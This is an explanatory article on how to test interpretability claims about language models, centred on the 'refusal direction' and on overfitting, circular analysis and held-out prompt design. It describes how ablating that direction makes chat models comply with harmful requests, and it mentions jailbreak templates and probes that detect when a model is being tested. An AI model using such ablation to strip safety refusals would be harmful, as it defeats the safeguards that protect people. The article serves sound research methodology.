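# Testing interpretability claims about language models: held-out prompts, jailbreak prompts and success criteria set in advance

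## What does an interpretability experiment claim, and what would show it to be wrong?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, produces text using billions of numbers that it learned in training rather than ones people set by hand. Its developers can observe what it does without knowing how it does it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a behaviour by linking it to some internal part of the model, such as a component that retrieves facts or a pattern of numbers that makes the model refuse a request.

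In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test whether the descriptions are correct. Each description is a hypothesis, and it is useful only if some experiment could show it to be wrong.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers (18 to 80 in the models of the main example below). The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next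 token of the answer is chosen using those probabilities.

Layers add to the activations instead of overwriting them. If $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the activation at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)},$$

where the attention part (Attn) brings in information from other token positions and the MLP part transforms each position on its own. The running total is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so anything that an early layer writes there stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

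To find a concept in these lists, researchers look for a direction rather than a single number, or neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream there is also no mathematical reason to favour a coordinate axis over a slanted line between axes. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, and researchers hope that the further an activation reaches along it, the more strongly the concept is present. This works well for some concepts and poorly for others, which models seem to store in curved or spread-out forms, and Barez and colleagues describe the idea as a useful approximation, not a universal law. Directions are attractive in practice because they are easy to compute, remove and add, which also makes claims about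 them easy to test.

### The refusal direction

Training teaches chat models to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed that in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses. Others had steered models with directions before, but this claim became the starting point for a line of later tests because it concerned a behaviour people care about and anyone with the model's weights could check it.

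They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests (the estimation prompts), then chose among the candidates using another 32 of each (the selection prompts). The harmful estimation prompts came from the public collections AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and the harmful selection prompts came from HarmBench, also public. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. No instruction appeared in more than one set.

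A chat prompt ends with a few fixed marker tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. At these post-instruction positions the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun to answer, which makes them a sensible place to look for whatever settles the answer's character. At every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations over the harmful estimation prompts, averaged them over the harmless ones, and subtracted:

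$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

This is the difference in means. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is the direction. The original length also matters because it is the distance between the two averages. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction positions, which gives 160 candidates.

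Two interventions then show what a candidate does. Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}).$$

Activation addition pushes the activation the other way, by adding the full difference in means:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}.$$

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, where real models have thousands, the harmful average is $(4, 6)$ and the harmless average is $(1, 2)$. The difference in means is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful request with activation $(5, 5)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ along the direction, so ablation subtracts $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A harmless request with activation $(2, 1)$ has a component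 of 2, and ablation also takes it to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which makes the two requests indistinguishable. Adding $(3, 4)$ to the original harmless activation gives $(5, 5)$, the same as the original harmful one. Because ablation changes the harmless activation too, an experimenter has to measure whether that change does any damage.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer, so that the model could never represent it, but added the vector only at the layer it came from. They applied both interventions at every token position.

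Choosing one candidate required a quick score for refusal. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, such as "I cannot", so the authors added up the probability $P$ that the model gives to such opening tokens at the start of its answer, and took the log-odds, $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. Zero means even odds of a refusal, and negative values mean that the model leans towards answering. With this score each candidate went through three tests on the selection prompts:

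- Ablating it should lower the refusal score on harmful requests. The candidate with the lowest average won, provided that it also passed the other two.
- Adding it should induce refusal on harmless requests, with an average score above zero.
- Ablating it should barely change what the model does with harmless requests. The measure here was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation, and the limit was 0.1.

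KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities $Q$ departs from another, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and grows as they differ more. Suppose the untouched model gives one token 90 percent and another 10 percent. If the ablation shifts this to 80 and 20, the divergence is about 0.04 (with natural logarithms) and the candidate passes. At 70 and 30, it is about 0.12 and the candidate fails. The test covers only the first token of the answer, predicted at the last position of the prompt, so a candidate that damaged only later parts of the reply would still pass.

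"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" excludes candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers. Removing a direction found that late might only stop the model from producing the word "I", which often begins a refusal, without switching off whatever leads to the refusal.

For Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12. Ablating it lowered the average refusal score on harmful prompts to −9.7, odds of roughly 1 to 16,500, and adding it raised the score on harmless prompts to 7.7. For Llama-3 70B, adding the selected direction brought the score on harmless prompts to only 0.126, which is a 53 percent chance of a refusal opener. That is just above the threshold, so both models count as passes.

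The final test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, stated plainly without any jailbreak wording, and 100 new harmless requests from Alpaca. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

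### Five claims in one sentence

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" combines at least five claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

**One can read the property from the direction.** This is the weakest of the claims. It means that activations reach further along the direction when the model is about to refuse than when it is about to answer, so a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could tell the two apart. The claim is wrong if the projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ sorts new prompts no better than guessing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a success here would support the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could hold some other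 concept that drives both the activation and the refusal. In the running case, harm is an obvious candidate for that concept. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful ones, so harm and refusal were closely correlated in the data. Arditi and colleagues allow that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

**The direction is necessary for the behaviour.** Ablation tests this claim, which fails if the model still refuses once the direction is removed. In practice the result is a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of the behaviour that disappears. For example, if a model refused 98 of 100 requests before ablation and 7 after it, the score would be $1 - 7/98$, or 0.93. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a partial result for another behaviour, answers that derail.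 After ablation, 9 derailed answers remained in one half of the data and 5 in the other, so most of the behaviour depended on the direction but some of it had another cause.

Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the direction is necessary for a particular refusal only if the model would have answered that prompt had the direction been absent. An average over many prompts does not establish this. The objection is weaker for a language model than for a patient in a drug trial. Arditi and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable next token, so an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the direction and compare the responses. The comparison does not show whether the ablation disturbed something else that refusal depends on.

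**The direction is sufficient for refusal.** A direction can be enough to cause refusal without being the route by which a model normally refuses. Arditi and colleagues tested the claim that adding the vector makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. That claim is wrong if the model keeps answering or produces gibberish when the vector is added at the stated strength. Barez and colleagues use "sufficient" for a more demanding test, which keeps the proposed part, replaces the activations of everything outside it with reference values, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A direction could pass the first test and fail the second completely, because refusal also requires the parts of the model that process the request and generate the reply. Readers therefore need to know which test a claim of sufficiency refers to.

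**Its effect is specific.** Ablation should change refusal and leave other behaviour more or less as it was. An equally large effect on unrelated behaviour would refute this claim. The test is needed because an intervention that broke the model would abolish refusal too. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as a ratio, the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the experimenter picks controls that no intervention could disturb, the ratio will always be high. Arditi and colleagues used the KL limit as a first screen and later compared the models' scores on standard capability benchmarks.

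A claim about what a component does can pass several tests and still fail on specificity. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information between token positions, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, he found a set of five heads that appeared to perform clock-time arithmetic. Switching them off cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Task information could be read from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. He then moved that head's activation from a prompt that asked for an addition into a matched prompt that asked for a subtraction. If the activation carried the instruction to add, this should have raised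 the score of the sum. The score rose by 1.209, but it rose even more, by 1.338, when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. This suggests that the head carried broad information about the prompt rather than the operation "add".

A paper may claim that its finding holds beyond the prompts and models it studied. Every experiment tests particular prompts on particular models, but the sentence reporting the result usually mentions neither. A well-run test in which the finding fails on a new kind of request or a new model refutes the general claim, but not the original result. Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen models in five families, a wide range by the standards of the field. Their range of prompts was much narrower: plain requests in the main experiment, plus one adversarial string tested on one small model in a side study. They say that their findings may not carry over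 to larger or proprietary models. Joshi and colleagues argue that the ablation result shows that intervening changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

Later work has both widened and narrowed the scope of the claim. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the method to models that take sound as input, and ablation again made a model comply on held-out clips. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differ geometrically. Yet ablating one direction built from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal across the categories. So "single" in the 2024 title seems too strong as a description of all refusals, though they do seem to share a large common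 component.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with what the method could establish. In roughly half, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, not unreliable findings. The title of the refusal paper uses "mediated", which a reader could fairly take to assert any of the five claims.

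Loose wording would do less harm if the experiments behind it were hard to pass, but Barez and colleagues argue that they often are not. They write that papers in the field tend to show results on carefully selected examples, a narrow range of prompts, or the capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out the failures and any measure of how much of the behaviour the method covers. Many also lack a comparison with simple alternatives, such as random activations or a purely behavioural method. Cherry-picking is less of a concern with Arditi and colleagues' experiment, which scored all 100 requests on all 13 models. Its baseline is weaker, because the main comparison is between a model with its refusal direction removed and the same model unmodified, which doesn't show what removing some other direction would have done.

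## How can an analysis overfit the prompts that produced it?

An analysis overfits when it reflects chance patterns in its own data, so that its result looks stronger on those data than on new data. In an interpretability experiment, this can happen when researchers average activations to compute a direction, choose the best of many candidates, or revise the experiment after seeing the results.

### Noise in the estimated direction

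Prompts in the same class differ in topic, length and wording, and these differences scatter their activations around the class average. Suppose that an activation has $d$ dimensions and that the scatter in each one is independent, with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ prompts then has a variance of $s^2/n$ in each dimension, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of $2s^2/n$. Adding this up over all the dimensions gives the expected squared length of the noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ in the difference in means:

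$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\|^2 = \frac{2ds^2}{n}.$$

With $d = 4096$, a typical width for a model of 8 billion parameters, and $n = 128$, the number of estimation prompts per class in the refusal experiment, the squared length is $64s^2$, so the noise is about $8s$ long. Even if the model made no distinction between the two classes, their averages would sit $8s$ apart along the estimated direction. Individual prompts scatter by only about $s$ around their class average in that direction. A cut halfway between the averages would therefore nearly always sort all 256 estimation prompts correctly, but new prompts would show no gap between the classes.

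The false separation appears because each prompt shifts its class average slightly towards itself. In 4,096 dimensions, the direction can point partly towards all 128 harmful prompts and away from all 128 harmless ones, even if the prompts in each class have nothing in common.

Now suppose the true gap is $10s$. The noise lies almost at right angles to it, so the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the gap on the estimation prompts is $\sqrt{100 + 64}\,s = 12.8s$. On new prompts, the gap along the estimated direction is only $100s/12.8 = 7.8s$, because only part of the true gap lies along that direction. Ablating the estimated direction makes the two averages coincide on the estimation prompts, but on new prompts it leaves a gap of $\sqrt{100 - 61}\,s = 6.2s$ in other directions.

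The same calculation for other numbers of prompts gives these gaps, in units of $s$:

| Prompts per class | Estimation prompts, no true gap | Estimation prompts, true gap of 10 | New prompts, true gap of 10 | New prompts after ablation, true gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 33.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 32 | 16 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 128 | 8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 2.7 |

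With 32 prompts per class, the measured gap is nearly twice the true gap on the estimation prompts and about half the true gap on new prompts. So a weak result on new prompts can come from a poor estimate of the direction, even when the claim about the model is true.

Real activations overfit less than this because their dimensions do not vary independently. A change of topic or length changes many of them together, so most of the scatter lies in far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. If 100 dimensions carried all of it, each with a spread of $s$, $d$ in the formula would be 100. At 128 prompts per class, the noise would then be only $1.25s$ long, two identical classes would overlap heavily, and a true gap of $10s$ would measure $10.1s$ on the estimation prompts and $9.9s$ on new ones.

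A probe that fits a separate weight to every dimension overfits more easily than a difference in means. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how language models handle questions that are politically sensitive in China. Probes trained on 48 prompts, half of them sensitive, classified those same prompts with 100 percent accuracy in all nine models. But when Frank shuffled the labels at random in Qwen3-8B, the probes still reached 100 percent at nearly every layer, because a flat boundary can almost always split 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labeled. Frank also used cross-validation, which trains a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest in rotation. Accuracy then fell to about 50 percent, or chance, with shuffled labels but stayed between 73 and 100 percent with the true ones.

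Using too few prompts can also mislead a researcher about how similar two directions are. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Frank compared each model's political direction with its direction for refusing harmful requests. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine fell from 0.83 when eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts defined the refusal direction to 0.06 with 120 pairs. In GLM-4-9B it rose instead, from −0.11 with eight pairs to 0.93 with 120 at an early layer. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

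Frank blames the small sample, but that doesn't fully explain the result for Yi. Repeatedly drawing eight pairs from the larger set gave a confidence interval for the cosine only 0.10 wide, so chance alone is unlikely to produce 0.83. The original eight pairs probably differed in kind from the larger set. The choice of political prompts also mattered. GLM's cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces noise but doesn't remove a peculiarity they all share.

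### Choosing the best of many candidates

A search can produce an impressive winner even if every candidate is equally good. Suppose that 128 candidate directions would each leave refusal at 30 percent when ablated, and that a researcher scores them on 32 selection prompts. The expected count is 9.6 refusals, but the luck of the prompts moves it up and down. Any one candidate has a chance of about 1 in 180 of showing three refusals or fewer. Among 128 independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about even, because

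$$1 - (1 - 0.0055)^{128} \approx 0.5.$$

The best candidate will typically show three or four refusals out of 32, or about 10 percent. On new prompts, the refusal rate will go back to 30 percent.

Candidates in a real search are not independent. Neighbouring layers yield similar directions, and all the candidates are tested on the same prompts, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If the 128 candidates behaved like ten independent ones, the winner would seem to leave about 18 percent instead of 10. Using more selection prompts also helps. With 128 prompts and fully independent candidates, the winner would seem to leave about 20 percent.

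The search in the refusal experiment was about this size. For Llama-3 8B, excluding the last fifth of the layers left 130 of the 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues scored them by average log-odds rather than by counting refusals, so the 10 percent figure does not apply. A useless candidate would not reach the winner's score of −9.7 by luck alone. They measured the reported refusal rates on separate prompts, so a lucky score could have led them to choose the second-best direction but could not have inflated those rates.

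Frank's search was larger and less well protected against overfitting. On Qwen3-8B it covered five ablation strengths, 12 layers and three types of direction, for a total of 180 conditions. The strength multiplies the component that the ablation subtracts, so a strength of 1 is ordinary directional ablation. Frank tried 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, all of which reverse the component's sign instead of reducing it to zero. At 2 most refusals persisted, at 8 they were gone, and at 20 the model's answers began to lose coherence.

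Frank chose the strength partly on the prompts used to measure its effect, since four of the eight prompts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests appeared in both sets. Eight prompts are also few for a search over 180 conditions. Even if every condition independently left half of the refusals in place, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one condition showed no refusals on eight prompts. Frank's results look less random than that, because refusals faded as the strength rose, but the overlap makes the size of the effect hard to trust.

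Frank acknowledges the overlap and considers the problem resolved by a clean rerun, which used two Tiananmen prompts to choose the strength, two others to test it, and eight more on a wider range of topics. The model refused none of the ten test prompts before ablation, so the rerun cannot show that ablation stops it from refusing. After ablation, it still refused neither of the Tiananmen test prompts, but at two of the six layers it refused one of the other eight.

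Choosing a layer after seeing the scores has a similar effect. Frank reports each probe's cross-validated accuracy at its best layer and, as a check, its average accuracy over a band of middle and late layers fixed beforehand. In six of eight models, the two figures were within six percentage points. In the other two, they were 94.8 and 78.8 percent (GLM-4) and 99.0 and 83.3 percent (Phi-4). Some of this difference must be real, because layers differ in what one can read from them, but one cannot tell how much from the best-layer figure alone.

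### Revising the experiment after seeing the results

Researchers also choose prompts, exclusions and a judge, which is the rule, classifier or person that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Suppose an ablation leaves 25 refusals on 100 prompts. After reading them, the researcher drops ten of the refused prompts as badly worded, which leaves 15 refusals on 90 prompts. Five of those refusals contain some useful information, so the researcher switches to a judge that counts them as answers. These choices lower the refusal rate from 25 percent to 11 percent without any change to the model.

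Each of these decisions might be reasonable, but looking for faults only among the cases that went against the claim biases the result. Nobody checked whether some of the 75 answered requests were also badly worded, or whether a stricter judge would have called some of those answers refusals.

The choice of judge can change the result substantially. Frank compared how a human and several AI judges classified the same 96 answers to politically sensitive questions. The human found evasion in 16 percent of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 32 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45 percent. A researcher who chose among these judges after seeing the figures could make the same model look more or less evasive.

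Keeping a separate set of test prompts doesn't protect against this, because they become selection prompts once a researcher changes the experiment in response to them. This kind of revision is also harder to correct for than a search, because researchers usually don't count their revisions, whereas Frank's 180 conditions are on record. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of one branch of brain research, describes how researchers with no intent to deceive can spend months going back and forth between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they no longer know which came first.

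A rule for excluding prompts is safer if it doesn't depend on the result. Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the unmodified model was inclined to answer and harmless ones that it was inclined to refuse. This rule didn't depend on the effect of the ablation, so it only narrows the claim to requests that the unmodified model tends to handle as intended.

Even this kind of rule can mislead if the starting behaviour is itself random. Suppose a model samples its answers and refuses certain prompts half the time. If a researcher keeps only the prompts it refused on the first run, the refusal rate will fall from 100 to 50 percent on the second run without any intervention. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes the same problem in brain data. In its example, researchers find no overall effect of a treatment on a group of neurons. They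 then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and the neurons that started low appear to have become more active.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued publicly about these errors in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, and researchers search for voxels whose activity follows a task or a personal trait. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. They argued that neither the scans nor the questionnaires were reliable enough to produce correlations that high. They estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an observed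 correlation of about 0.74.

Vul and colleagues sent a survey to the researchers behind 55 papers and received replies about 53. In 28 of those papers, the researchers had computed the correlation separately for every voxel, selected the voxels where it was high, and then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues tried this procedure on noise, with 10 simulated subjects and 10,000 voxels each. The selected voxels showed very high correlations and produced a tidy scatter plot.

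In their example from outside neuroscience, they compared ten days of temperature readings from Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87. Because they chose those stocks for how well they fit the ten days, there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold on the eleventh.

Selection can also create a false contrast. One of the surveyed papers reported that activity in a brain region called the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that spot because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. An interpretability researcher would create a similar imbalance by comparing the best of 128 candidate directions with a single random direction.

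Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed that splitting data into training and test halves does not prevent overfitting if all the data has already been used for selection. They took real scans of people looking at pictures, selected voxels using all the data, and then split the scans. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the task the person was performing with more than 90 percent accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect for object type and produced a spurious one for task. Researchers make the same mistake when they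 choose a layer using all the prompts and only then split them into training and test sets.

The error, often called double dipping, was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 papers (42 percent) and could not tell in another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since a claim might not depend on the faulty analysis and the distortion might be small.

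Vul and colleagues went further and urged the researchers concerned to reanalyse their data and publish corrections. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, objected that this cast suspicion on sound statistical methods. They called the argument overstated and said its main points were already familiar to the field. But many papers in the two surveys contained the practice, so researchers evidently continued it even if the problem was well known.

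Both critiques proposed using independent data for selection and for the final measurement, for example by splitting the scans in half. Kriegeskorte and colleagues added that in cross-validation, researchers must repeat the selection from scratch in every round, without the data held back for testing. Advice to authors and reviewers now routinely covers circular analysis, and *Ten common statistical mistakes* includes it. The problem persists, and *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* still describes circular analysis as especially tempting for neuroscientists because their datasets are so large.

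*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a famous false positive in brain imaging, applies this history to language models. It counts unstable estimates and missing corrections for multiple comparisons among the field's failures, but argues that ordinary statistical practice can fix these. The harder problem, it says, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

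## Which prompts should be held out, and how?

Estimating a direction and choosing between directions, layers, token positions or doses (the strength and extent of an intervention) both fit the result to the prompts used. Measuring how well the chosen direction works therefore requires a third set, the test prompts, used only to compute the reported figure. This set must be large enough to make that figure precise. If an ablation leaves 10 percent of refusals in place, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 test prompts and 6 points with 25.

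A researcher with too few prompts to split into three sets can use nested cross-validation, which runs one cross-validation inside another. Suppose there are 200 prompts, half of them harmful, and a probe could read any of 30 layers.

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds of 40 and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 160 prompts into four inner folds of 40. At each layer, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, rotating until every inner fold has had its turn.
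3. Choose the layer with the best average score and train a new probe there on all 160 prompts.
4. Score this probe once on the 40 prompts set aside.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

The procedure trains 605 probes, and no prompt used to choose a probe's layer is later used to test that probe. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score measures how well the whole procedure works rather than any one probe. A researcher who wants to publish a single probe or direction repeats the selection on all 200 prompts and reports the nested score as an estimate of its performance.

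Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used nested cross-validation to test probes that tell harmful requests from harmless ones in four small chat models. Every model reached an AUC of at least 0.990. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in every fold, all the harmful requests came from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca. Nested cross-validation guards against a lucky choice of layer, but it can't reveal that a probe has learned features specific to one dataset.

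Kwon therefore tried a probe on XSTest, a collection of alarming-sounding prompts. Some are harmful, while others are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). The probe gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and flags it as harmful above 0.5. Harmful AdvBench requests averaged 0.97, but harmful XSTest prompts averaged only 0.49. Kwon then added a second source of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct, to the training data:

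| Training data for harmful requests | Mean score, harmful XSTest prompts | Mean score, harmless XSTest prompts | AUC on XSTest | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 12% |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 64% |

The second source raised the scores of harmful and harmless prompts equally, by 0.40. The AUC hardly changed, so the probe was no better at telling the two apart and just flagged more of both. Testing only harmful prompts would have made this look like a large improvement.

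### Four kinds of hold-out

How far a result carries depends on what the test prompts have in common with the estimation prompts. The usual options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Held-out prompts | What they usually share with the estimation prompts | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of one dataset | Source, topics, format and language | The result holds for more prompts from this dataset |
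| A different source | Broad topics, format and language | The result doesn't depend on one collection's habits |
| A different topic or harm category | Format and language | The result extends to subjects that played no part in estimation |
| A different format or language | Subject matter | The result doesn't depend on layout or on particular words |

A random split can make a result look much more stable than it is. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 29 datasets. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between folds. When the probes were trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, for each dataset in turn, the standard deviation was between 0.25 and 0.30. Some of this variation arises because only seven datasets contained both classes. On a dataset with a single class, a probe that favours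 one answer will be nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The study also found the kind of shift that Kwon saw on XSTest. One probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within datasets, but 0.747 when all the held-out prompts were pooled. It ranked prompts fairly well within a dataset, but its scores were generally higher in some datasets than in others. So a test on a new source should report both how well the probe ranks prompts and its error rate at a fixed threshold. One new source is also too few when results vary this much between sources.

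Holding out a source exposes a shortcut that a probe has learned, but removing the shortcut requires different training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies probes that estimate how well a language learner writes. Examiners set different essay topics at different levels, so within one collection a probe can use the topic as a stand-in for skill. A probe that does this scores worse when tested on an entirely separate collection.

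A topic hold-out tests whether a result extends to new subject matter. For refusal, a researcher could compute the direction without any requests about fraud and then test it on fraud. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used this method for probes that predict which tasks a model prefers, training on 13 topics and testing on the fourteenth, with each topic held out in turn. The study also trained a baseline probe on a text embedding, a numerical summary of the task's wording from a separate model. The probe trained on the model's own activations did better than the baseline, and the gap was larger on unseen topics. Without the baseline, good performance on a new topic might have meant only that a task's wording predicts how attractive it is.

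Format can be an even easier shortcut than topic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is in a test or in ordinary use. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions and ordinary prompts look like casual chat, so a probe can score nearly 100 percent by recognising the layout. The researchers rewrote prompts so that each layout appeared in both contexts. They then tested a probe trained on the usual pairing against prompts with the layouts swapped, and trained another on all four combinations so that layout no longer revealed the context. They also matched the lengths of the benchmark-style test prompts and the casual ordinary prompts, because length could have been another shortcut.

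The order in the table is only a rough guide. A translated copy of an estimation prompt may be an easier test than a new English prompt from another source. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates but concludes that no split is right for every purpose. A claim about English requests typed by ordinary users doesn't need a test in Chinese, but a claim about refusal in general needs several of these hold-outs, as well as tests on unseen families of jailbreak prompts and on other models.

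### Near-duplicates and templates

A hold-out fails if copies of the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held out each of eight scenario types in turn and ran the Chinese and English versions separately. If it had mixed the languages and split the scenarios at random, a probe could have trained on a translation of a scenario in its test set.

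Prompts built from templates cause the same problem on a larger scale. HarmBench includes 1,212 prompts that each place one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 jailbreak templates. These templates are ready-made wordings meant to get a model to answer. Each request therefore appears about four times and each template about 13 times. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of the prompts to estimation, about 99 percent of the test prompts will repeat a request from the estimation set, and nearly all will repeat a template.

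The remedy is to assign whole groups of prompts, instead of single prompts, to either the estimation set or the test set. Grouping by request tests whether the claim holds for new requests in familiar templates. Grouping by template tests it on familiar requests in new templates. Testing both at once leaves few test prompts. If a fifth of the requests and a fifth of the templates go to the test set, only 4 percent of the prompts, about 48, are new in both respects. About 64 percent remain for estimation, and the researcher has to leave out the other 32 percent because only the request or only the template is new.

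Prompts from a different source aren't necessarily new, because public collections overlap. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated refusal directions from the same three public sources of harmful instructions as Arditi and colleagues. After comparing these instructions with their test prompts from seven other public sets, they removed 143 of the 720 harmful instructions, or a fifth. They removed only 10 of the 18,793 harmless instructions in the estimation pool and none of the 6,264 in the selection pool. Harmful requests from different collections evidently resemble one another far more than everyday instructions resemble them.

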